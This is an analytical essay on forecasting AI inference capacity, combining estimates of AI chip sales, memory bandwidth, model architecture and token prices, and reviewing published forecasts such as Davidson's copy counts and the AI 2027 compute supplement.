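The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory and higher bandwidth. Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* reports up to 1.9 times the H100's throughput on Llama 70B, although bandwidth is only 1.43 times as high. The extra memory capacity could explain the difference. With two chips and 8-bit weights, the share of memory left for KV caches rises from 56% to 75%, or 1.34 times, and 1.43 × 1.34 is about 1.9. The match may be partly coincidence, because the gain also depends on the test's settings.

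Patel and colleagues argue that developers respond to each increase in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with larger models and longer contexts until memory is scarce again, so forecasters should not expect these increases to leave chips with spare memory. Nvidia plans to put 1,024 gigabytes of HBM in each Rubin Ultra package. If the argument is right, the added memory would mostly lead to bigger models.

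### Counting the world's chips

Chip makers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI infers them from revenue, other financial disclosures and analysts' reports. It divides AI chip revenue by an estimated price, using an assumed mix of products, and gives a 90% interval for most results. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimates sales of about 541,000 B300s, with an interval from 461,000 to 638,000. The estimates for Amazon and Huawei are rougher.

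Epoch AI then converts every chip into H100-equivalents based on its 8-bit speed. A B300 therefore counts as 2.5 H100s, the same as a B200, even though the B300 has faster 4-bit arithmetic and more memory. The H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as only 0.15, although its bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second is higher than the H100's. H100-equivalents are thus a poor guide to how much text a chip can generate.

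Adding up Epoch AI's estimates for one quarter of each year gives:

| Third quarter | H100-equivalents sold | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 74,000 | – |
| 2023 | 394,000 | 5.3× |
| 2024 | 1.36 million | 3.5× |
| 2025 | 3.89 million | 2.9× |

The steady decline in the last column is partly an artefact, because AMD, Amazon and Huawei enter the data only in 2024, which inflates that year's growth. For Nvidia and Google alone, sales grew 2.6-fold in 2024 and 3.1-fold in 2025.

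To estimate bandwidth, Epoch AI multiplies each quarter's shipments by the bandwidth of each chip. The main difficulty is that Nvidia's accounts combine the H100 and H200. Epoch AI models the changeover from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve and fits the curve to six public data points, such as a reported total of about 2 million H200s. When it varied the specifications of chips that come in several versions, total bandwidth stayed between 68 and 75 million terabytes per second, and annual growth stayed between 4.0 and 4.5 times.

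All of these figures cover chips sold, including some that wait months for a building or a power connection and others that have failed or been retired. Epoch AI leaves out depreciation, reasoning that new sales far outweigh it.

### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI alone has published several growth rates, and they measure different things:

| What grew | Growth per year | Period |
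|---|---|---|
| Quarterly sales, 8-bit speed | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Quarterly sales | About 6× | 2023 |
| Quarterly sales | About 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Yearly additions, H100-equivalents | 2.7× | 2024 to 2025 |
| World stock, H100-equivalents | 3× | 2025 |
| Compute capacity, in the compute-crunch study | 3.4× | Trend as of May 2026 |
| Memory bandwidth, in the same study | 4.1× | Trend as of May 2026 |

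The 3.3-fold figure has a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI presents it as growth in total available capacity, but the fit uses quarterly sales. If sales grow at a constant rate for long enough, total capacity grows at the same rate. When sales growth slows, total capacity grows faster than sales for a few years.

According to Epoch AI, the world stock tripled in 2025, and additions were 2.7 times those of 2024. With the stock at the end of 2024 set to one unit, additions in 2025 were two units, which brought the stock to three. If additions then grow 2.5-fold each year, they will be five units in 2026, and the stock will reach eight, about 2.7 times its level a year earlier. In 2027 the stock will grow about 2.6-fold.

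The longer trend includes the surge of 2023, when companies bought H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) uses data from 2024 onward and finds that new capacity grows 2.5 times a year. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports signs of a further slowdown, though it isn't statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations, as Nvidia has only recently started shipping Rubin. For a forecast that starts now, 2.5 is the better rate for additions, because nothing in the data since 2024 resembles the surge that raised the longer average.

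Counting each chip at its fastest precision gives much higher growth in computing speed. From the third quarter of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, the total 8-bit speed of the chips Nvidia sold per quarter rose about 7-fold, or 2.6 times a year. If Blackwell chips (the GB200 and GB300 generation) are counted at their 4-bit speed and older chips at their 8-bit speed, the rise is about 17-fold, or 4.2 times a year. Operators get the extra speed only when they do the arithmetic at 4 bits.

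*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the 16-bit computing speed of leading clusters grew 2.5 times a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6 times a year, so each accounted for about half of the growth. The overall rate matches the rate for quarterly sales by coincidence, since the largest clusters can grow faster or slower than the world's supply.

It is odd that total memory bandwidth worldwide should grow faster than total computing speed, since computing speed grows faster on individual chips. A change in the mix of chips could cause this, but Nvidia's sales don't show this effect. Applying the bandwidths in the chip table to its sales in the same two quarters, including the Chinese versions, gives a 6.3-fold rise in bandwidth, or a factor of 2.5 a year, which is slightly less than the growth in 8-bit speed.

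The 4.1-fold rate may instead reflect how the total accumulates. Epoch AI's data begin in 2022, and a running total that starts near zero grows very fast in its first years. A rate from such a series is not comparable with one from quarterly sales, so the difference between 3.4 and 4.1 is weak evidence that memory is catching up with arithmetic.

### The Inference Performance Index

Computing speed and memory bandwidth have separate growth rates, but a forecaster usually wants a single rate for the work that chips can do. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines arithmetic, memory and communication between chips in a single score, Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), the index models how much of a fixed agent workload each system can serve and expresses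 the result in GB300s.

On this measure, a GB300 has about 25 times the capacity of an H100, so an H100 scores about 0.04. The GB300 is only 2.5 times as fast in 8-bit computation. Networking accounts for part of the difference. A GB300 in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the modelled capacity of a B300 in a group of eight, although both use the same generation of silicon. Larger groups can spread a model's experts over more chips, which leaves more memory for caches.

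Low precision could account for another large part. At 4 bits, the GB300 performs 7.6 times as many operations per second as the H100 does at 8 bits. If the index uses that 4-bit speed, memory and networking need to account for a factor of only 3.3.

Li applies the index to Epoch AI's sales data in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The 2.6-fold growth is close to the 2.7-fold growth in stock calculated above for 2026.

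The extra growth comes from replacing one kind of chip with another, which can happen only once per generation. Suppose the world had only H100s and GB300s, and a GB300 had ten times the agent capacity of an H100 per unit of 8-bit speed. If the GB300s' share of total 8-bit speed rose from 30% to 60% in a year, average agent capacity per unit would rise from 3.7 to 6.4, or 1.7 times. Multiplying this by the 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity gives 4.5, nearly the published result. If GB300s then replaced every H100, the average would rise only to 10, a further gain of 1.6 times.

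Agent capacity would keep growing 4.6-fold a year only if Rubin and each later generation brought a similar improvement. Nvidia's 30-fold result for Rubin suggests that Rubin could do so, at least at high speeds per user. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) also puts Rubin's cost per token 35 times lower than the GB300's.

The index is also a model, so its result depends on the workload. A 25-fold advantage on long agent sessions doesn't apply to short prompts, where arithmetic matters more. For short prompts, growth in 8-bit or 4-bit computing capacity is still the better measure.

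### What limits supply

**Memory and packaging.** CoWoS, the main packaging process for AI chips, mounts the processor and its HBM side by side on a layer of fine wiring. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. Chip designers could get more processors by outbidding phone and computer makers, but there were few other buyers to outbid for HBM and CoWoS capacity.

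Both inputs roughly doubled in a year. CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, and the memory maker Micron put the HBM market at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Additions of computing capacity grew 2.7-fold over the same period, so the rest of the growth came from better chips.

HBM supply is hard to expand because HBM uses more silicon than ordinary memory and more of it is lost to production defects. Patel and colleagues report that one of SK Hynix's ordinary memory chips stores 85% more per square millimetre than the company's HBM3. Makers must also cut vertical connections through the HBM layers and bond the layers into a stack, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. Taller stacks give each AI chip more memory, but more of them fail. If each layer succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of eight-layer stacks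 work, compared with 89% of twelve-layer stacks.

Evidence on the shortage in 2026 is less direct. In July, Huxiu still named HBM, advanced packaging and power as the constraints pushing companies towards specialised inference chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), updated in November, says demand still exceeds supply. Chips could be scarce for reasons other than HBM, so neither article proves that HBM is still the tightest constraint.

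According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third quarter of 2026, up 65% from the quarter before. Together they had the computing capacity of 2 million H100s, twice that of the previous quarter's shipments. So at least one large buyer could get much more memory and packaging within a few months. But if HBM supply is fixed in the short run, some of Google's gain may have come at the expense of other chip designers.

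The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice New York City's consumption. The B300s that Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2025 have a combined rated power of 0.76 gigawatts, excluding cooling. A B300 needs about 550 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for an H100, so Blackwell reduced the power needed for a given 8-bit speed by only about a fifth.

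At that efficiency, expanding computing capacity 2.5-fold each year would require at least doubling power each year. Expanding capacity for agents requires much less extra power, because a GB300 handles 25 times as much agent work as an H100 while using about twice the power.

Local politics could slow construction in the United States, where 72% of the AI computing capacity shipped since 2022 has gone. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that 13 states account for 70% of the data-centre capacity planned for 2028. Ten of those states held elections for governor in November 2026, and nine candidates wanted to pause new data centres. A pause would delay the use of chips more than their production, so it would not appear in sales data at first.

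Buyers spent about $120 billion on AI chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, based on the sum of Epoch AI's quarterly figures in 2025 dollars. Spending in 2025 was 1.6 times the 2024 level, and each dollar bought 1.9 times as much performance. Performance per dollar rose unusually fast that year because buyers were moving to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Since 2023, it has risen 49% a year on average.

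If that average continues, spending must grow about 1.7-fold a year for additions to grow 2.5-fold a year. Chip purchases would then reach about $2.6 trillion in 2030. If additions grow 3.4-fold a year, purchases would reach about $12 trillion, roughly a tenth of today's world economy. This is a rough calculation because Epoch AI measures performance per dollar in a unit that reflects both speed and precision. Even so, the higher rate looks implausible through 2030 unless chips get cheaper much faster than they have.

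Financing may already be tightening. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, growth depends on borrowing or outside investors.

### Extrapolating computing speed and bandwidth

A forecaster who starts from the stock should add each year's shipments to it. Applying the sales growth rate to the stock gives a different answer when sales and the stock are growing at different rates. The next table starts from the tripling of the stock in 2025 and ignores retirements. The second column assumes that shipments grow 2.5-fold a year, and the third assumes that the stock itself grows 3.4-fold a year, the rate in the compute-crunch study.

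| End of year | Stock if additions grow 2.5× | Stock if it grows 3.4× |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| 2027 | 6.8 | 12 |
| 2028 | 17 | 39 |
| 2030 | 108 | 454 |

By 2030 the two forecasts differ by a factor of four.

Arithmetic and bandwidth need separate extrapolations because a system can produce only as much as the scarcer one allows. Suppose moving data takes *R* times as long as doing the arithmetic. Output then grows with bandwidth, at 4.1 times a year on Epoch AI's rates, until the two times are equal. From then on, arithmetic is the limit and output grows 3.4-fold a year. The number of years until the change is:

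years = ln(*R*) / ln(4.1 / 3.4)

| Data time divided by arithmetic time | Years until arithmetic is the limit |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 3.7 |
| 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 12.3 |

The 2.7 row is for Kimi K2.6 with a cached prompt of 128,000 tokens, at peak specifications and without speculative decoding. With Epoch AI's fitted efficiencies, the ratio is 5.8 and the change takes more than nine years. Arithmetic already limits the processing of new prompts in large batches, which is why Epoch AI's projection shows growth of about 3.4 times a year at every context length it modelled.

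The waiting time is very sensitive to the growth rates of computing speed and bandwidth because it depends on the small difference between them. If bandwidth grows 4.5-fold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, a 2.7-fold gap closes in 3.5 years. If computing speed grows 4.1-fold a year, the top of the range for sales, the gap never closes. In Nvidia's recent shipments, computing speed grew 2.6-fold a year and bandwidth 2.5-fold, which would slowly widen the gap. A forecast for cached agent sessions should therefore use the bandwidth rate throughout and not count on a few years of faster growth.

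## How much work each token will take in future models

Forecasting tokens from chip supply requires choosing a model, and that choice can change the answer as much as several years of chip production. *The Epoch Brief* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Jason Li that the chips shipped from 2025 through 2027 could run 30 to 60 million agents at once with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, or 1.9 billion with the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The second figure is 32 to 63 times the first. If the world's stock of chips grows about 2.6-fold a year, it will take around four years to grow by the same factor.

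Doubling a model's active parameters halves the compute ceiling, and doubling its cache bytes per token halves the cache bound.

### Recent open models

Developers of open models publish both quantities, or enough information to work them out:

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Precision | KV cache per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 4-bit weights, 8-bit cache | 35 KB |
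| GLM 5.3 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 8-bit weights, 8-bit cache | about 50 KB |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 4-bit experts | about 5 KB |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4-bit experts | about 3.6 KB |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 16 billion in decode, 8 billion in prefill | 4-bit cache | 0.89 KB |

Some of the cache sizes are calculated from other figures. Vultr, a cloud company, fits 691,392 tokens of GLM-5's cache into 64.5 gibibytes, which is 100 kilobytes per token, probably at 16 bits. Storing the cache at 8 bits would roughly halve that. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* describes GLM 5.3 as the 744-billion-parameter GLM 5.2 with more training. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives that model's cache as 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of V4 Flash's. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that, at a context of a million tokens, V4 Flash's cache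 is 7% the size of the older V3.2's and V4 Pro's is 10%. Together, the two papers' figures imply that V4 Pro needs about 5 kilobytes per token.

The next table compares Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on one GB200 chip. It uses the chip's 8-bit speed, because *DeepSeek-V4* notes that current hardware multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit inputs no faster than it multiplies two 8-bit numbers.

| | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
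|---|---|---|
| FLOP per token | 64 billion | 98 billion |
| Compute ceiling (tokens per second) | 78,000 | 51,000 |
| Cache for 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 0.65 GB |
| Cache bound (tokens per second) | 1,800 | at least 12,000 |

On short prompts, Kimi's ceiling is about 1.5 times V4 Pro's. In long sessions with cached prompts, V4 Pro's ceiling is about seven times Kimi's, and possibly higher, because V4 Pro reads only part of its cache for each token. A forecaster therefore has to assume a context length to rank the two models.

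Developers have made models sparser, which has slowed the growth of arithmetic per token. Total parameters were about six times active parameters in GPT-4, 18 times in DeepSeek V3 and 33 times in V4 Pro. From V3 to V4 Pro, total parameters grew 2.4-fold but active parameters only 1.3-fold. If the leaked figures for GPT-4 are right, V4 Pro does less than a fifth of GPT-4's arithmetic per token.

Lower precision has helped memory more than arithmetic. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, 4-bit expert weights will speed up arithmetic only on future hardware, which could in theory run these operations a third more efficiently. Precision also can't keep falling for long, since going from 4 bits to 2 would only halve the size of the weights again, assuming the model still worked well.

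### Attention designs that shrink the cache

The KV cache has shrunk far more than the arithmetic per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports a 437-fold reduction in cache bytes per token since the company's first model, which implies that the first model needed 389 kilobytes per token. At 128,000 tokens of context, one request would need 50 gigabytes of cache in the first model and 0.11 gigabytes in the latest.

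Part of the reduction comes from multi-head latent attention, which Kimi K2.6 also uses. The model stores one compressed vector per token in each layer instead of separate keys and values for each attention head. *The economics of speculative decoding* gives the vector's size as 576 bytes per layer at 8 bits. Over Kimi's 61 layers, that comes to 35 kilobytes per token, the same as Epoch AI's figure.

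DeepSeek V4 also compresses its cache along the length of the text. Some layers merge roughly four neighbouring tokens into one cache entry, and others merge 128. In the lightly compressed layers, a small mechanism called an indexer ranks all the entries, and attention reads only the top 512 or so. V4.1 Flash also shares cache entries between layers and stores them at 4 bits. As its context grows from 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each output token rises by only a quarter.

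Reading fewer cache entries doesn't by itself free any memory. Zhang separates cache compression, which reduces what a chip stores, from sparse attention, which reduces what it computes. LMSYS's *HiSparse* (2026) explains that sparse attention normally requires the whole cache to stay in the chip's memory, even though each step uses only a small part of it. GLM 5.3 has this problem on older chips. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Optimizations, Part 1* (2026) describes using the server's ordinary memory to hold entries the indexer hasn't selected when space on the chip runs short. This let eight H200s run the model at its full context of a million tokens, which they couldn't do before. The indexer's own cache stays on the chip and still grows with context.

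For sparse models, the formulas in the earlier sections therefore need two values of *K*. The cache bound depends on the bytes a chip reads for each token, while the largest possible batch depends on the bytes it stores.

A forecaster who multiplies the full gain from these designs' smaller caches by the threefold gain from speculative decoding will overestimate output. At 16 bits, arithmetic limits a B200's speed only above about 281 operations per byte. *The economics of speculative decoding* calculates that latent attention performs about 240 operations per byte when generating one token at a time, and 476 when checking two. Attention therefore becomes limited by arithmetic as soon as a draft model proposes one extra token. In Llama 3, attention performs only about eight operations per byte for each token checked, which leaves plenty of spare arithmetic capacity for checking drafts.

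### Larger models and longer tasks

Developers have used part of these savings to build larger models. *GLM-5 Memory Requirements Explained* (Marie, 2026) reports that Z.ai increased total parameters from 355 billion in GLM 4.7 to 744 billion in GLM-5 about two months later. Moonshot increased them from one trillion in Kimi K2.6 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. These are total counts, so arithmetic per token may have grown less.

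Contexts have also become longer. Epoch AI cites data from OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, in which the average request has about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens, and coding agents average around 25,000 input tokens. The median AgentX request has 142,000 input tokens. Epoch AI estimates that, when the whole prompt is new, the same chips running Kimi K2.6 produce one-fortieth as much output with 128,000 input tokens as with 8,000.

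For cached prompts, more efficient attention has more than offset the growth in context length. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash needs 114 megabytes to store 128,000 tokens, less than half of what Kimi K2.6 needs for 8,000. New prompts still require arithmetic for every token, but V4.1 Flash cuts prefill arithmetic by about half. It builds much of its cache from the output of its lower 20 layers, so most prompt tokens can skip the upper 20.

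Reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, which raises the number of tokens per task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs productively. Harder tasks often need more steps, and the operator pays for those steps each time a model performs the task, but it can spread the cost of training over all its users.

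*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 posted prices with benchmark scores and finds that quality-adjusted token prices fell in 2025 and 2026, but the price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens. The task data cover a shorter period than the token data. Still, forecast tokens per second can grow rapidly while the number of tasks the same chips can complete grows much more slowly.

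### Estimating the size of closed models

Analysts estimate the size of closed models from their price and speed. Epoch AI compared Kimi K2.6, priced at $4 per million output tokens, with GPT-5.5, priced at $30. It guessed that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% on its models and that Moonshot sells Kimi nearly at cost. GPT-5.5 would then cost about $15 per million output tokens to serve, 3.75 times as much as Kimi, so Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5.5 is significantly larger.

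If serving cost were proportional to active parameters, GPT-5.5 would have about 120 billion, but this estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Assuming a margin of 75% instead of 50% would cut it to 60 billion. The choice of chips could change it even more. SemiAnalysis found that serving GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second per user cost up to five times less on Nvidia's chips than on AMD's. If OpenAI had a cost advantage that large, the same prices would fit a model with 600 billion active parameters, though the advantage would probably be smaller at ordinary speeds.

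Prices also change without any change in the underlying model. *DeepSeek R1* has the same architecture as V3, yet its release helped cut the price of reasoning models relative to other models from 83 times to 0.51 times within two quarters, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that Google raised the price of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Flash, after the models had attracted users.

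Output speed is even less informative about model size, because operators choose the speed when they set the batch size. A large model in small batches can easily run faster than a small model in large ones. In Epoch AI's spot checks, Kimi K2.6 ran at around 35 tokens per second, GPT-5.5 at 30 to 35, Claude Opus 4.7 at 40 to 45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 to 60. These speeds don't establish that GPT-5.5 is about the same size as Kimi, or that Claude and Gemini are smaller.

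### Fixed size and fixed capability

Epoch AI's projection that capacity will grow 3.4-fold a year assumes that the model stays the size of Kimi K2.6. A forecast at fixed capability instead estimates how many tokens of today's quality future chips could produce, assuming that the model shrinks as developers learn to get the same results from less computation.

DeepSeek's models can be compared without relying on prices. Before the final stages of training, V4.1 Flash matched V4 Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding, and it did 5% to 10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. Excluding attention, V4 Pro performs 882 trillion operations for a request with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. V4.1 Flash, released about five months later, performs 160 trillion, which is 5.5 times fewer. The finished V4.1 Flash still trails much larger models on scientific agent tasks that need expert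 knowledge, so the saving depends on which capability the forecaster holds fixed.

Price data are available for many more models. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That price fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an extreme example. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, for $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question.

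Other studies find slower declines:

| Study | What stays fixed | Price falls each year by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Benchmark score, using the cheapest model | 13 |
| Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress* | Benchmark score | 5 to 10 |
| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Capability, speed and context window | 3.4 |
| Zhu, September 2026 version | Estimated quality | 2.1 |
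| Zhu, September 2026 version | The model itself | 1.1 |

Much of the spread comes from what each study averages. Roodman tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score and measures cost per question, so the result includes savings from shorter answers. The two lower quality-adjusted figures come from prices per token across many models, including ones that few careful buyers would choose. Quality is also hard to measure. When Zhu left out benchmarks that models may have seen in training, the ranking of models barely changed, but the annual price decline shifted by 0.49 log points, a factor of 1.6.

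A forecaster can't multiply growth in chip supply by the full fall in prices, because part of that fall comes from better chips. Hardware performance per dollar has risen about 1.5-fold a year, so dividing the 13-fold yearly fall in prices by 1.5 leaves roughly 8.7-fold for everything else: smaller models, shorter answers, better serving software and thinner margins. If all of that came from using less computation, capacity at fixed capability would grow about 880-fold in two years, compared with 12-fold at fixed model size.

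The 880 is too high as a central estimate. Margins and competition account for an unknown share of the price decline, and a commenter on Roodman and Bye's article points out investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss. The decline also slows. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but at only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. At the slower rate, the same calculation gives about 115-fold growth in two years, which is still ten times the growth at fixed size.

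A forecast that holds capability fixed suits jobs that today's models already do well, such as summarising documents. Forecasting the number of copies of a future frontier system requires an estimate of that system's size when it arrives, and it could be much larger than today's systems. Buyers have so far tended to switch to better models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the average price paid per token fell only 17% a year while the quality-adjusted price fell 71%, so customers took most of the gain as higher quality rather than cheaper tokens.

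## Published forecasts of total inference capacity

Published forecasts of inference capacity all divide a stock of chips by what one copy of a model needs, but the stocks differ greatly. The oldest forecast uses the chips that trained a single model, while the newest uses three years of world chip production. The results range from 300,000 copies of GPT-4 to nearly 2 billion agents.

### Turning a training cluster over to inference

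When a developer finishes training a model, it can use the same chips to run it. The calculation needs four inputs: the FLOP used in training (*C*), the training time in seconds (*T*), the number of active parameters (*N*) and the tokens per second that each copy generates (*r*). During training, the cluster performed *C* / *T* operations per second on average. Each copy needs 2 × *N* × *r* operations per second, so:

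copies = *C* / (2 × *N* × *T* × *r*)

Davidson's 300,000 copies of GPT-4 come from this formula, with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, 115 days, 500 billion parameters and 10 tokens per second.

Model size cancels out if the amount of training data is known. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token: 2 for the forward pass and 4 for working out how to adjust the weights. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes 6 × *N* × *D* FLOP, and the formula becomes:

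copies = 3 × *D* / (*T* × *r*)

A model twice the size needs a cluster twice as large to train in the same time, and that cluster can run the same number of copies of the larger model. Only more training data or a shorter training run increases the number of copies. Davidson expected each new GPT generation to have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6. The tenfold increase in copies comes entirely from the extra data. This shortcut fails when much of the training is reinforcement learning, because generating practice answers takes only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, but the first formula still works.

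GPT-4's size was unpublished, so Davidson inferred it from a rule of thumb that training is most efficient at about 20 tokens per parameter. Using the leaked figure of 280 billion active parameters instead would raise the count to about 540,000. The method's weakest assumption is that inference runs at training speed. At 10% of peak, the count falls to roughly 160,000. The formula also leaves out memory and the work of processing prompts.

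### Clusters that don't exist yet

The LessWrong essay that compares copies of a human-level system with the number of human researchers applies this method to later years. It uses Epoch AI's projections of the largest possible training run in each year and assumes that every run lasts 100 days. Developers rarely train for more than 180 days, because their chips and methods would be out of date by the end. A 2027 run of 3.9 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would need a cluster that computes at 4.5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

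The harder input is the FLOP per token of a model that nobody has built. Three possible choices give very different counts for the 2027 cluster:

| Assumed model | FLOP per token | Copies at 10 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Sized by the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter | 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 4 million |
| Same size as Davidson's GPT-4 | 10<sup>12</sup> | 45 million |
| Same size as Kimi K2.6 | 6.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 700 million |

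The essay also uses several assumptions of its own. One is that the ratio of training FLOP to FLOP per token stays at GPT-3's value of 900 billion to one, which gives 7,800 copies at 13 tokens per second for a training run of any size. The ratio is three times the 300 billion tokens in GPT-3's training data, so holding it constant implies that developers will never train on more text than they used for GPT-3. The essay calls this its least appealing method.

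Another method holds the FLOP per token constant, on the grounds that better algorithms have offset the growth of models. The essay starts from a rough estimate that ChatGPT was serving 9 million tokens per second and scales it up with the size of the training run. A 2030 run about 9,000 times as large as GPT-4's gives 6 billion copies at 13 tokens per second, nearly 800,000 times the first method's count. The starting figure covers everything OpenAI served, not what GPT-4's training cluster could serve. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also assumed constant FLOP per token in 2024 when he predicted perhaps 100 million human-equivalents.

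The essay also considers dividing the 2030 cluster's computing power by an estimate of the brain's computation instead of a model's. Joe Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, judged that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, given the right software. By that estimate, the cluster would support 22 million human-equivalents.

Even with the model fixed, the count depends on how many tokens per second are taken to equal one person. The essay lists 1.2 for typing, 1.7 for inner speech (Aschenbrenner's figure), 5.3 for reading and 13.3 for Davidson's speed, so the count can vary elevenfold. A person also works about 8 hours a day while a chip can run for 24, so the essay allows a further factor of three when counting workers instead of copies.

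The essay's last adjustment is for models that need more tokens than a person to do the same work. If each token is worth a thousandth as much, a copy of the model has to generate a thousand times as many. The printed formula divides by each token's relative value when it should multiply, so it would give a less efficient model a larger population.

### Why not count all the world's chips?

A training cluster contains only a small part of the world's supply of AI chips. Inference can also run on older chips and in smaller data centres, so a developer with a valuable model could rent many more chips than it trained on. By this argument, the right number to divide is the world's total stock of chips.

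The essay considers this but counts only the training cluster, because rival companies would be competing for the same chips and a government project would probably exclude outside hardware for security reasons. It suggests multiplying the result by two or three if several developers reach human-level AI at about the same time.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates that OpenAI's largest training run at the end of 2024 probably used about 100,000 H100s. The company had access to about 460,000, and the world had the equivalent of 8.5 million. Davidson's method would therefore count less than a quarter of the company's chips and about 1% of the world's. The world total has risen quickly since then. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million chips in total by the end of 2025.

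The training cluster is suitable for estimating a developer's inference capacity in its first days with a new system, before it has rented more chips or moved customers off the ones it has. Over a year or two, a company could shift most of its chips to a model that earned more than the alternatives, and the training cluster would then seriously understate its capacity. The world's stock of chips is suitable for estimating total labour or total revenue, but it overstates what any one company could run.

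### The AI 2027 compute forecast

Dean's forecast counts one company's inference chips. It is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. In the summary, Dean says that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed.

Dean forecasts that the world's stock will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. The leading company would use an average of 15 million in the last quarter of 2027, and 6% of that is about a million. Dean expects the company to hold the share at 6% because it would have plenty of AI researchers by then but too few chips for their experiments. Dean calls the estimate of world supply an informed forecast and the breakdown of the company's usage, including the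 6%, a best guess.

The million H100-equivalents are 10,000 hypothetical inference chips. Each has the silicon area of 60 H100s and the computing speed of 100 H100s, with 720 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 17.8 terabytes of memory. Dean calculates mainly from bandwidth, which usually limits decoding speed.

**Reconstructing the bandwidth calculation.** The worked example uses a model with 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits. After reserving 1.8 terabytes for other purposes, each chip has 11 terabytes left for KV caches. This is enough for 440 requests of 20,000 tokens each, so one request's cache takes 25 gigabytes. Each pass reads the parameters and the caches, 16 terabytes in total, which the chip can do 45 times a second.

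The company can increase speed by spreading one set of weights over several chips and serving fewer requests per chip. The first and last rows below are Dean's two extremes. For the first quarter of 2027, Dean gives only a total, which is 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second on 4,000 chips. Using four chips for each set of weights reproduces that total.

| Arrangement | Chips per set of weights | Requests per batch | Data read per pass | Tokens per second per copy | Tokens per second per chip |
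|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies | 1 | 440 | 16 TB | 45 | 19,800 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 4 | 300 | 12.5 TB | 230 | 17,300 |
| Fastest | 10 | 10 | 5.3 TB | 1,350 | 1,350 |

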